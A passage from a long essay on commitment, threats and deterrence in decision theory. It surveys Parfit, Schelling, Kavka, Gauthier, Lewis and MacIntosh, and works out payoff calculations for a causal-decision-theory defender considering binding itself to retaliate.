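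Parfit's owner, however, has made himself immune to the robber's threat rather than bound himself to retaliate. The robber threatened the children's lives to make the owner open the safe. Once that threat can't sway the owner, shooting the children would gain the robber nothing. The owner doesn't threaten to harm the robber in return, and the drug gives him no means of doing so.

In the table of attacker and defender, the attacker gains 10 from the attack itself, whether or not the defender gives in. The immunity provided by Parfit's drug would not change that gain, but retaliation would deter the attacker by changing its payoff from 10 to −100. Immunity protects against extortion, while retaliation can also deter attackers who want the defender out of the way. However, retaliation requires weapons that survive the attack, whereas immunity requires only that the other side depend on the victim's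 cooperation.

Schelling gives a political example of immunity to threats. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats tried to persuade the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, that he would do his country irreparable damage if he did not become more reasonable in its dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. He wore pyjamas and reportedly wept, and the diplomats were apparently unsure whether he understood them. Schelling remarks that a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself, and that people probably won't threaten such a person in the first place.

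His chapter also gives an example of someone protected by the prospect of retaliation. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks safely past the London police. He keeps one hand on a rubber ball in his pocket, and if he pressed it, he would blow up himself and anyone trying to arrest him. The police believe he would do it, and that belief protects him until someone seizes him, without his having to be unresponsive to threats.

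The two protections also fail differently. If the robber doesn't notice the drug's effects and shoots a child, the owner loses the child, whom opening the safe might have saved. If an attacker doesn't notice that a defender is bound to retaliate, the defender suffers the attack it would have suffered anyway and then loses a further 5. Schelling warns of a similar failure in *The Strategy of Conflict*. If one side is too obstinate or ignorant to heed a threat, and the other isn't persuaded of this in time and has bound itself to carry out the threat, both lose.

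Parfit uses the robbery to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational for a while. He does not think this makes the owner's behaviour under the drug rational, and he defends the distinction again in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (Parfit, 2001). But the owner has a reason to drink the drug however one judges that behaviour, because he can see beforehand that it will probably save his family.

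### Binding after the missiles may have been launched

A defender will often be unsure which stage the attack has reached. Suppose it has good evidence of an attack and is 90 per cent sure that the missiles are already in the air. If they aren't, binding would have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the launch. The chance of success is therefore 10 per cent of 60 per cent, or p = 0.06. This is just above the threshold, and binding is worth 105 × 0.06 − 5 = 1.3. So even a defender that is nearly certain it is too late can have a reason to bind itself, provided that c is close to zero. If a mistaken report could set off the retaliation, that risk would belong in c and could easily outweigh a gain of 1.3.

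The defender could do better by binding itself to retaliate only against missiles launched after the attacker has received the news. If the missiles were already in the air by then, the defender would not have to make a useless response. The expected gain in the last example would rise from 1.3 to 0.1 × 58 = 5.8. But the defender would need to know when the attacker launched and when it received the message. This condition would also encourage the attacker to avoid receiving messages, which Schelling lists among the defences of a threatened party.

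After impact, binding cannot undo the damage, but the attacker may have more missiles. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the prospect of more damage makes people give way, and that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Suppose that the defender lost 60 in the first salvo and would lose another 40 in a second. It can still bind itself to retaliate if and only if the second salvo comes. It then loses nothing more with probability p and 45 more with probability 1 − p, whereas it would lose 40 more if it stayed unbound. Binding is therefore better when 45p exceeds 5, that is, when p is above about 11 per cent.

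More generally, if the defender expects to lose a further R by staying unbound, and binding is free, it pays to bind when

p > 5 / (R + 5)

The smaller the part of the country that remains to be protected (R), the higher the chance of success must be for binding to be worthwhile. When R is 0, binding isn't worthwhile even if success is certain.

The condition "only if the second salvo comes" matters because a defender that answers the first salvo by destroying everything the attacker values has nothing left with which to deter the second. Schelling discusses this in connection with cities, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026). He says that a country attacks the enemy's forces to prevent them from doing damage, but spares the enemy's cities to keep them at its mercy. The cities can serve as hostages during a war only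 while they are standing. Schelling treats attacking the forces and sparing the cities as separate ideas, each to be judged on its own merits.

### One city at a time

In the comment about the RevengeBot, an attacker destroys a CDT agent's cities one by one. Suppose the defender has ten cities, each worth 10 to it, and the attacker gains 1 from each one it destroys. Retaliation would again cost the defender 5 and leave the attacker with −100.

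If both sides know that the defender has ten cities, retaliating for the first won't build a reputation that saves the other nine. After losing the tenth city, the defender has nothing left to protect and will not retaliate. Retaliating for the ninth therefore can't save the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier city, back to the first. This is the backward induction that rules out cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. It assumes that both sides are sure of each other's reasoning and that retaliation doesn't destroy the attacker's means of continuing.

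A defender that can rewire itself can still try to stop the attack. After the first loss it has nine cities left, worth 90, and should bind itself if doing so has more than about a 5.3 per cent chance of saving them, by the formula above. The threshold is about 9 per cent after five losses and 33 per cent when one city is left. The attacker should also be easier to deter than before. It now gains only 1 from the next city and loses 100 if the defender retaliates, so it will stop if it thinks the chance of retaliation is more than 1 in 101.

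An actual RevengeBot would answer any retaliation with an all-out strike, so the defender's loss could be much greater than 5. If the attacker was going to take every city anyway, the strike only makes the defender lose them sooner, but a defender that believes the attacker might have stopped after one or two has far more to lose by retaliating.

The attacker also helps the defender by proceeding slowly. Once it has destroyed a city, the defender knows the attack is real and has time before the next one to bind itself and show the attacker that it has done so. The commenter's defenceless CDT agent must therefore be unable to change itself, or unable to show that it has. If it could easily do both, it would have become a RevengeBot by the second city at the latest, or before the first if it had any foresight.

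### Why a foresighted agent would not wait

Yudkowsky notes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a causal agent that thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance, and considers it reasonably likely to arise, will prefer a decision procedure that takes only one box but is otherwise the same as its current one. A defender can likewise think about an attack long before one is imminent.

Suppose that a defender sees a 10 per cent chance of facing an attack some day. If it binds itself now, the binding will have a 95 per cent chance of preventing that attack. If it waits until the attack is imminent, binding will have only a 10 per cent chance of working, but the defender will lose nothing by binding itself and will need to do so only if the crisis comes. Binding now is worth 0.1 × (105 × 0.95 − 5), or about 9.5, minus whatever the defender loses by binding itself early. Waiting is worth 0.1 × 5.5,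 or about 0.6. The defender should therefore bind itself now unless it would lose more than about 8.9 by doing so. If the chance of ever facing an attack were only 1 per cent, a loss of 0.9 would be enough to make waiting better. An agent that rewires itself at the last second was therefore not necessarily foolish to wait, since it may have thought an attack too unlikely to justify binding itself earlier.

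Another difficulty with acting early is that if a defender can easily undo its binding, an attacker may expect it to do so when the time comes. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, analyse this with a model in which players cannot simply choose to be committed. Both players announce what they intend to do at a fixed deadline. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but each change carries a penalty, which rises from zero at the start to a prohibitive level at the end. Early announcements mean little because the players can easily reverse them. The players become committed gradually, as one change after another becomes too heavily penalised to be worth making.

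Caruana and Einav motivate their model with Schelling's army that burns its bridges. If the army burns them first and can't rebuild them, the enemy has reason not to attack, but if the enemy can first commit itself to attacking, it wins easily. A model in which each side moves once has to assume who moves first, and Caruana and Einav wanted the two sides' incentives to determine this.

In the worked example, one firm already sells in a market and another may enter it. Each cell gives the existing firm's payoff first.

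| | Other firm enters | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Existing firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Existing firm doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The market opens at time 20, and changing plans at time t costs t. The existing firm and the entrant take turns, each with about a thousand chances to change its plan. After time 10 neither will do so, because the most that either could gain is the 10 that the entrant saves by withdrawing from a fight. If, just before time 5, the entrant plans to enter and the existing firm does not plan to fight, the existing firm can switch to fighting for slightly less than 5. The entrant will then withdraw, and the existing firm's payoff before costs will rise from 5 to 10, which makes the switch just worthwhile. The entrant can foresee this, so it never plans to enter, and the existing firm gets 12 without ever fighting or paying to change its plan.

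In the simple games, each firm moves once. If the entrant moves first, it enters and the existing firm puts up with it. If the existing firm moves first, it has to fight to keep the entrant out. In the full model, the existing firm's ability to start fighting later is enough to keep the entrant out. Caruana and Einav prove that, for almost all games with two players and two actions, the equilibrium does not depend on who moves when, as long as both can revise their plans often enough.

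The same method gives an encouraging result for the defender. Suppose both sides face the same rising penalty for changing plans. A defender that has announced retaliation would gain 5 by abandoning the plan, so it becomes committed once the penalty exceeds 5. The attacker would gain 100 by calling off the attack, so it remains free to do so until the penalty reaches 100. The defender is therefore committed long before the attacker is, and the attacker, foreseeing this, gives up. The defender may not need to announce retaliation in advance, because once the attacker began to prepare, the defender would accept a penalty of almost 100 to announce it then, and the attacker would withdraw.

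Having little to gain from backing down helps the defender here. Caruana and Einav find that, when neither side wants the clash and both face the same costs of changing plans, the side with less to gain from backing down commits first. The attacker would commit first only if its cost of changing plans rose more than twenty times as fast as the defender's.

An attacker may be able to call off a missile launch with little loss until someone gives the order, but a few minutes later it can't stop the attack at all. The model also assumes that both sides know the deadline and can see each other's plans. In a surprise attack, the attacker chooses the deadline and tries to conceal it, so a defender that waits for the best moment to bind itself may not learn when that moment was until the missiles explode.

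## Whether a rational agent can intend a useless retaliation, and carry it out

Machines, commanders and drugs are roundabout ways of ensuring retaliation. It would be simpler for the defender to decide, before any attack, to strike back if attacked, and then to do so if an attack came. If it could really decide this, and the attacker could tell that it had, the attacker would stay away, at no loss to the defender. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can form such an intention, and about whether an agent that had formed it would be rational to act on it.

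### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, built his argument on what he called a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes the following:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, it probably has to intend to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people if the attack comes.
- That intention would very probably prevent the attack.
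- The attack and the sanction would both do very great harm, in roughly equal amounts, or the sanction would do less.
- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to inflict the sanction.

A defender that could bluff successfully would not need to intend to retaliate. In Kavka's example, nation N fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. Kavka concedes that bluffing is usually promising and that few real situations will meet all his conditions. But he notes that writers on nuclear strategy often said that only a real intention to retaliate would deter.

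Kavka's reasons against retaliating are moral. By retaliating, Nation N would kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race. The defender in the example has a self-interested reason, because it would lose a further 5 by retaliating. The argument requires only that the agent regard its reason against retaliating as conclusive.

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He assumes that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Suppose that being attacked has a utility of −100, that retaliating would lower this to −105, and that intending to retaliate has a 95 per cent chance of preventing an otherwise certain attack. Forming the intention then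 has an expected utility of 0.05 × (−105), or −5.25, compared with −100 for not forming it. If the attack happened anyway, retaliating would still have a utility 5 lower than holding back.

This conflicts with a principle that most moral philosophers have taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly any better if the neighbour keeps quiet. Kavka replies that intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what the attacker does. The defender adopts it to prevent the occasion for acting on it, and may have no wish to retaliate, only a willingness to run some risk of doing so.

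So the defender has excellent reason to want this intention. Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot have it. An agent that does not treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for itself is not morally good, and one that does but is still disposed to retaliate is not rational. A similar argument applies to a self-interested defender, which knows that after an attack it would have a reason to hold back and none to retaliate. A rational agent's intentions agree with its view of the reasons for the intended act, so the defender cannot rationally intend to retaliate.

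Kavka says that a defender who pledges to itself that it will strike back is only attempting to form the intention. Some exceptional people may be able to give themselves a disposition to retaliate just by pledging, but he would not call the result a rational intention, because the agent's view of the reasons for retaliating would have played no part in producing or justifying it. People can sometimes intend things for no reason without being irrational, but he thinks they are irrational if they do so while recognising significant reasons against the act.

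A deliberately formed intention, Kavka explains, is both the end of one act and the beginning of another. It can be judged by what forming it achieves or by what carrying it out would achieve. These judgements usually agree, but they differ for a small country that can keep a larger one from invading only by being ready to resist, even where resistance would be suicidal. Such a country would have to change its values, its reasoning or its circumstances to become ready to resist. Kavka calls the change self-corruption if it would make the agent morally worse.

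Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, uses the term agent-irrationalism for Kavka's position, on which the threat is rational but only a partly irrational agent can make it sincerely. Kroon defends agent-rationalism, the view that a fully rational agent can form and keep the intention to retaliate while knowing that it would be irrational to act on it. He points out that the early nuclear strategists would have found Kavka's compromise worthless, because they believed that governments that threatened retaliation were doing what any fully rational agent would do in their place.

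### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka's argument depends on his claim about what intentions are. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) supports that claim with a case that involves no enemy and no moral question. A billionaire offers to pay someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will establish whether he has the intention. If he does, the money will be in his account by 10 a.m., hours before the time for drinking, and he will then be free not to drink the toxin.

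He would gladly suffer a day's illness for $1 million. But by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. He can foresee having a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, so he doesn't expect to. He cannot avoid this problem by planning to intend tonight and change his mind tomorrow, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink.

His son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that he bind himself. He could sign an agreement to give everything he owns to his least favorite political party if he doesn't drink the toxin, or hire a killer to shoot him if he doesn't. But his daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such incentives, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, he can only mutter that he will drink the toxin.

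Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it, so the person offered the money can't earn it just by telling himself to drink. Similarly, someone offered money to believe that the moon is hollow can't believe it just because doing so would pay.

The defender intends to retaliate only if attacked, and will probably never have to do so. The man with the toxin, by contrast, reaches the time for drinking whether or not he has won the money. The defender's intention may still be hard to form, because it has to be true that the defender would retaliate if attacked, and the defender knows that it would then see only a reason to hold back.

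MacIntosh argues that an agent can arrange for things it cannot directly intend. In MacIntosh's changed version of the offer, the billionaire instead pays $1 million for drinking the toxin right now, and the man can easily intend to drink it. Likewise, a defender that can't intend to retaliate can intend to press a button that starts an automatic retaliation machine, because pressing it helps to prevent an attack. A CDT agent that can't just decide to retaliate can therefore still use Schelling's devices.

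### From a rational intention to a rational retaliation

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier agreed with Kavka that a rational agent can't intend an irrational act, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that forming the intention to retaliate can have the highest expected utility, so it can be rational. If a rational agent can intend only rational acts, then carrying out the retaliation must be rational too.

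This argument is not convincing on its own. MacIntosh compares it to inferring that something is true because one would benefit if it were. A critic could equally well start from the premise that retaliating is irrational and conclude that nobody can rationally intend it.

MacIntosh reconstructs Gauthier's fuller argument. An agent that picks the best act at every moment can't make a credible threat. It would do better if it became an agent that first picks the best disposition to have and then acts on it, so by its own standards it should become one. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to adopt, provided that nothing has changed except in ways the agent had allowed for. Critics call this the inheritance principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition.

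As the calculation for an imminent attack showed, a free commitment is worth making even if it has only a 10 per cent chance of preventing an otherwise certain attack. The defender should then form the intention to retaliate. In the nine cases out of ten where the attack still comes, Gauthier's principle makes it rational to retaliate and lose another 5, although the defender knows that this will achieve nothing.

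Mark Vorobej's *Gauthier on Deterrence* uses Gauthier's own principles to argue against this result. Once the attack has come, a disposition to retaliate is no longer the best one to have. If it is rational to act on the best disposition, it is then rational not to retaliate. Since one can't rationally intend an irrational act, a defender that foresees this can't rationally intend to retaliate even before the attack.

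Gauthier could reply that a sensible agent would not keep reconsidering, because it allowed for the chance of failure when it chose its disposition, and because a defender known to reconsider would deter nobody. MacIntosh thinks the same problem then arises for the disposition to stick to one's plans. It was the best disposition to have before the attack, but afterwards it is better to be disposed to reconsider. A threat may well be useless if the defender can drop it, but this gives the defender no reason to keep it once it has failed.

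The defender could adopt a disposition that it is unable to drop. MacIntosh compares such dispositions to doomsday machines in people's heads. They would answer Vorobej's objection as far as deterrence is concerned, because the defender would retaliate regardless of what it then thought best. But the defender would not be choosing to retaliate after the attack, and Gauthier wanted to show that a free and rational agent would choose to. Installing such a mechanism is a way of binding oneself, and nobody disputes that this can be rational.

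### The coconut

Parfit tests Gauthier's principle with a case about ignoring threats. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide anything from the other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The second person protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is reasonable because the first can see the change and does not want to die. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's principle implies that it would be rational for the second person to refuse and die.

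Gauthier at first accepted this, but later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. The fatal threat seems to defeat that belief, so the second person could hand over the coconut. Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved this person's life some time ago, and that rescuers have just landed, so giving way would no longer lead to slavery. Since the disposition did make his life go better, under the revised principle he should still refuse.

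Parfit thinks that, to avoid this result, Gauthier would have to say that acting on a disposition is rational only if one benefits from having it when one acts. But a retaliatory disposition no longer benefits the defender after it has failed to prevent an attack. The version of the principle that handles the coconut case therefore makes retaliation irrational.

Parfit reports a further objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had begun from the standard theory that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He argued that people would do better if they believed his own theory instead, and took this to support it. But the two theories contradict each other, so Gauthier's is false if the standard theory is true, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies about what people should believe. Gauthier later argued directly for his theory,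 but Parfit still objects that the benefits of believing a theory are not evidence that it is true.

### Two acts to judge

Gauthier had also argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must accept the acts it requires. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, replied that one can consistently accept the policy and reject the acts. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Lewis calls it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one, but sees no contradiction. CDT likewise treats binding oneself and retaliating as separate acts.

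In a footnote he raises a difficulty for his own view. An intention seems to be some combination of beliefs and desires about one's future acts. To give oneself the intention to retaliate, one would therefore have to give oneself something that would motivate retaliation, which would be a desire. But retaliating would then satisfy a desire, so wouldn't it be rational after all? Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire did not fit with the rest. Retaliation would satisfy that one desire while frustrating the agent's desires as a whole. (MacIntosh thinks that the agent should revise the conflicting preferences as well.)

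As the footnote shows, Lewis's reply removes the inconsistency that Gauthier saw but doesn't establish that a rational agent could acquire the intention just by deciding. On Lewis's account, one implants an intention by implanting a motive, so a defender with no motive to retaliate would have to change itself before it could intend to.

Lewis also thinks that someone who formed the intention to retaliate in order to protect his country, and who would now carry out a useless massacre, is partly good and partly evil. He sees no need for an overall verdict. Kroon counts this as a form of agent-irrationalism, but reports that Lewis accepted the label in conversation only if the standard for full rationality was very high, perhaps too high. Lewis thought that actual nuclear deterrence did not raise the paradox, since nobody in charge could ever know that a counterattack would be useless.

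### Why Gauthier changed his mind

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave up his defence of deterrence but not his view that it can be rational to carry out a commitment when one would gain by breaking it. In his main example, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has nothing to gain by helping once his own crops are in. If at each moment he does whatever is best from then on, he can't sincerely promise to return the help. The neighbour knows this, so each harvests alone.

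Gauthier thinks this farmer is reasoning badly. In his view, the farmer should compare whole courses of action, and only those he can actually choose. The farmer would do best if he made a sincere promise and then broke it, but he can't choose that, because someone who plans to break a promise is not making it sincerely. Of the courses open to him, promising and then helping is better than harvesting alone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational for the farmer to help when the time comes.

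Gauthier does not think it is rational to keep every promise. His test is whether carrying out a commitment leaves one at least as well off as if one had made none. Suppose someone rashly promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, and Gauthier says it is rational to break it if the friend would suffer only a minor inconvenience. But a buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 should still pay if it is worth $100 to him, because he does at least as well by paying as he would have done by never making the offer.

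By this test it is rational to drink the toxin, because $1 million with a day's illness is better than neither. Gauthier imagines that the billionaire would also accept a different arrangement, in which the man spends the night strapped to a couch with a tube in his mouth, and a timer releases the toxin at the appointed hour. Most people would agree that this was worth doing for the money. Gauthier asks why it would be less rational to make up one's mind to drink and avoid the uncomfortable night. The obvious answer is that the straps leave the man no choice in the morning, but if he has only made up his mind, he can still decide not to drink once the money is his.

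A second farming story shows what the test implies for threats. The farmer shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour who lives further along it. The neighbour proposes to stop helping, since the farmer will have to maintain most of the lane anyway. The farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the neighbour ignores him, the farmer must either carry out the threat or maintain the lane alone, which he prefers. He would also be maintaining it alone if he had never made the threat, so carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had not made it.

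| Commitment | Result of carrying it out | Result of never having made it | Rational to carry out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | Both farmers harvest together | Each harvests alone | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
| Let the lane go | Ruined lane | Farmer maintains lane alone | No |
| Retaliate after an attack | −105 | −100 | No |

Someone who has to keep a promise of this kind has already benefited from making it, as the farmer who owes help has already got his harvest in. A defender has to carry out its threat to retaliate only after the threat has failed to prevent an attack. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single threat is normally irrational. A rational agent that knows this can't make the threat sincerely.

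He had previously held that if making the threat was a good bet at the time, and the agent still thinks so, it should carry the threat out. He came to think that this ignores what the agent has learned from the failure, which is that the threat, however reasonable, did not make its life go better.

Gauthier admits that the new test can prevent useful promises too. Suppose the farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0, an average of 6.4, so he would like to promise his help unconditionally. But if he is unlucky, helping would leave him with 0, less than the 5 he would have got alone, and by the test he should then refuse. The best he can sincerely offer is to help if he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns his help, 0 if the farmer doesn't, and 9 if he never helps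 the farmer. The offer is therefore worth only 8 to him on average, so he declines, and both do worse on average than if they had helped each other.

### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier considers some threats rational because he treats them as parts of a policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating in a particular case may leave the firm worse off, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the firm is still better off than if it had never had the policy, Gauthier considers it rational to retaliate. Suppose a defender makes threats in 20 minor disputes. It gets its way in 19 of them, gaining 2 each time, and loses 5 by carrying out its threat in the last. It ends up with 33, compared with 0 if it had never had the policy.

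Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the agent who made it, a loss greater than everything the agent had gained or could expect to gain from its policy of making threats. If such a threat failed, the agent would see that it would have done better with no policy at all, so it would not carry the threat out. No rational agent that foresees this can sincerely make such a threat, however likely it is to succeed.

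The defender's threat in the example falls under this restriction because there is only one attack to deter. If the threat fails, the defender has no earlier gains to make up for the extra 5 it loses by retaliating, and it can't expect many later ones.

An extra loss of 5 is small, and a successful policy could make up for it. If the defender had already gained 38 from its 19 minor disputes, it would be left with 38 − 105, or −67, after retaliating. This is better than the −100 it would have had without the policy, so Gauthier's test would make retaliation rational. But if the attacker responded by destroying much of what was left, retaliation might add 50 to the defender's losses instead of 5. The defender would then end up with 38 − 150, or −112, and the threat would be apocalyptic even as part of this policy. Nuclear retaliation could easily lead to a loss that large.

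It is odd that the earlier gains should matter, because the defender keeps the 38 whether or not it retaliates, just as the man in the toxin puzzle keeps his $1 million whether or not he drinks the toxin. Parfit found the same problem with a disposition that had once saved someone's life and was now about to kill him.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that Gauthier's later theory protects the agent from an unlikely disaster by exposing it to a certain one. A defender who makes a threat that is 95 per cent likely to work can expect −5.25. Gauthier's later test rules out the threat, so the defender is attacked and gets −100. Gauthier concedes that a rational agent may be unable to make a threat that would save it from serious misfortune. He thinks no account of rationality can make an agent's acts look best from every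 point in its life.

MacIntosh also argues that Vorobej's objection applies to the promises that Gauthier still defends. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do better with a disposition to break his word. If he should always have the disposition that is best for him, he should now adopt that one, and the neighbour can foresee this. MacIntosh concludes that neither of Gauthier's theories makes it rational to keep promises or carry out threats, and that both recommend the same acts as the ordinary theory they were meant to replace.

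### What this means for a CDT agent

A CDT agent judges each act by its effects at the time, so it agrees with Lewis. But it can't come to intend retaliation just by resolving to retaliate, because the resolution doesn't change its later payoffs.

If Kroon is right, some rational agents can form the intention without any device. This might be true of people, who often stick to a decision because they have made it. It would not help a CDT agent that recalculates the best act each time it chooses. A past decision could influence such an agent only if the agent first changed its payoffs or its way of choosing, which would already be self-modification.

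Gauthier's 1984 theory implies that CDT is wrong about what to do after an attack. The fact that believers in the theory would deter more attackers doesn't give a CDT agent a reason to believe it, but does give the agent a reason to turn itself into one that acts on it. As Parfit points out, people should also acquire useful dispositions if they can under the standard theory, so the CDT agent and Gauthier can agree about how to prepare for an attack. They disagree about whether any retaliation would be rational, but this disagreement makes no difference to the attacker.

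The choice between Gauthier's two theories affects whether the attacker is deterred. Suppose a CDT agent could choose which theory its successor, the agent that exists after the change, would follow. A successor that followed the 1994 theory as Gauthier intended it would return the farmer's help and drink the toxin, but it would not retaliate after a single failed threat, so it would not deter the attack. The CDT agent would do better to choose the 1984 theory. It would also have to prevent its successor from choosing a new disposition after the attack, since by Vorobej's argument it would then decide not to retaliate.

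## What the agent would change in itself: reflexes, preferences or decision rule

A CDT agent that has decided to modify itself must choose what to change. It could install a reflex that launches its missiles after an attack, regardless of what it wants at that moment. It could give itself a desire for revenge that outweighs its reasons for holding back. Or it could replace its decision rule with one that carries out a plan that was useful to adopt, even after the plan has failed. An attacker that learns of any of these changes in time will not attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 0. The table shows how the modified agent would evaluate its options if it were attacked anyway.

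| What the defender changed | Value of retaliating | Value of holding back | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −105 | −100 | Holds back |
| Reflex | −105 | −100 | Retaliates, though it would rather not |
| Desire for revenge worth 10 | −95 | −100 | Retaliates because it prefers to |
| Decision rule | −105 | −100 | Retaliates because that was the best plan before the attack |

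Whether the defender changes its reflexes, preferences or decision rule, retaliation leaves it with −105 by its original values, so a change that fails to deter an attack always leaves it 5 worse off than not retaliating. The choice among the three depends on which attacks each covers, how easily an attacker can check it, and whether the successor would try to undo it.

### A reflex that bypasses choice

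A defender who installs a reflex keeps the same preferences but no longer decides whether to retaliate. MacIntosh imagines an exoskeleton that its wearer cannot remove and that pushes his finger onto the launch button if an attack comes. Only the choice to put it on has to be rational, because the wearer won't be choosing to press the button.

It is not obvious that the defender would then be retaliating at all, and MacIntosh's earlier paper gives the case on each side. Behaviour normally counts as an action if it comes from what the agent wants at the time or just before. After an attack the defender wants to avoid further harm, and the reflex makes it do the opposite, so the launch looks no more like its action than a sneeze would. But the defender earlier wanted a mechanism that would retaliate, and one that didn't would not have been what it wanted. If an attack comes, the launch therefore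 completes something the defender began when it installed the reflex, and MacIntosh calls this a rather "fat" action.

He compares it to a poisoning. Someone puts a slow poison in another man's soup and has a change of heart after the man has drunk it, but there is no antidote and the man dies. The poisoner killed him freely, but was no longer choosing to kill him once he had drunk the soup. The same seems true of the defender, which is responsible for the retaliation, which it chose before the attack but does not choose afterwards. The timing of that choice makes no difference to the attacker, which cares only whether the missiles will come.

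Because its preferences are unchanged, the defender would gain 5 by disabling its own reflex after an attack, and it may know better than anyone how to do so. The reflex can still deter if the defender might fail to disable it. If the attacker thinks the defender has a 90% chance of succeeding, attacking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the attacker stays away. If the attacker puts the chance at 95%, attacking is worth 4.5, and the reflex does not deter it.

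### How strong a desire for revenge must be

A defender that wants to retaliate has no reason to disable anything. Let v be the value the successor places on having struck back at an attacker. Retaliating is then worth −105 + v to it, and holding back is still worth −100, so it retaliates if v is more than 5. With v = 3, it would want revenge but still hold back, because −102 is worse than −100.

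A desire to retaliate that is only just above 5 can fail to deter. If the attacker keeps some missiles in reserve, retaliation might add 50 to the defender's losses instead of 5. A successor with v = 10 would then hold back, so an attacker that knew the successor's preferences could make itself safe by building such a reserve. The defender should therefore set v above the largest loss that retaliation is likely to add.

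There is also an upper limit on v, because above 105 the successor prefers being attacked and taking revenge to not being attacked at all. With v = 120, an attack followed by retaliation is worth 15 to it and peace is worth 0, so it has a reason to provoke the attack that the original defender wanted to prevent. The defender can avoid this by instead giving itself an aversion to leaving an attack unanswered, which lowers the value of holding back without changing the value of retaliating. The aversion must also be worth more than 5, but however strong it is, the successor can get no more than −105 from an attack and will always prefer peace. The aversion works like the forfeit in a binding contract, with the advantage that there is no third party to bribe.

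### Kavka's self-corruption

To become willing to retaliate, nation N in Kavka's example would have to weigh some of its reasons badly wrong, for instance by caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Yet its willingness would very probably prevent a catastrophe. Kavka's third paradox is that a rational and good agent can therefore be morally right to try to corrupt itself.

Kavka points out that a defender can hand retaliation over to a machine, to another person or to its own future self. A pledge won't produce a future self that will retaliate, so the defender has to start some causal process, such as a programme of re-education, that it hopes will change its beliefs and values. It thereby treats itself as an object for outside influences to shape, like a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

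N takes the unusual risk of later killing people on purpose, because the better its re-education works, the more deliberately it will retaliate if deterrence fails. Its position is like that of a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang and may later kill somebody deliberately. Someone who drives a patient to hospital too fast, by contrast, risks killing somebody by accident.

Good agents may be hard to corrupt, and one might think that N would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that it can do both, and keep bluffing if the re-education fails. Suppose that a bluff has a 50 per cent chance of preventing an otherwise certain attack, and that N would not retaliate if it failed. Bluffing alone is worth −50. Now suppose N also tries to re-educate itself, with only a 20 per cent chance of success, and that a genuine willingness to retaliate would prevent the attack 95 per cent of the time. The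 combination is worth

0.2 × 0.05 × (−105) + 0.8 × (−50) = −41.05

So the attempt improves N's prospects by about 9 even though it will probably fail. This figure leaves out any harm the new values might do in peacetime, which for a real government could be considerable.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a justified sacrifice of moral integrity makes no sense, because anyone justified in making it would have kept their integrity. Kavka replies that an agent can act rightly now and become a worse agent later as a result. Lewis likewise has no difficulty judging such an agent, which he considers good at first and evil afterwards. He compares its choice to a bargain with the Devil in which someone gives up his soul to save seven others and becomes as hateful as the rest of the damned.

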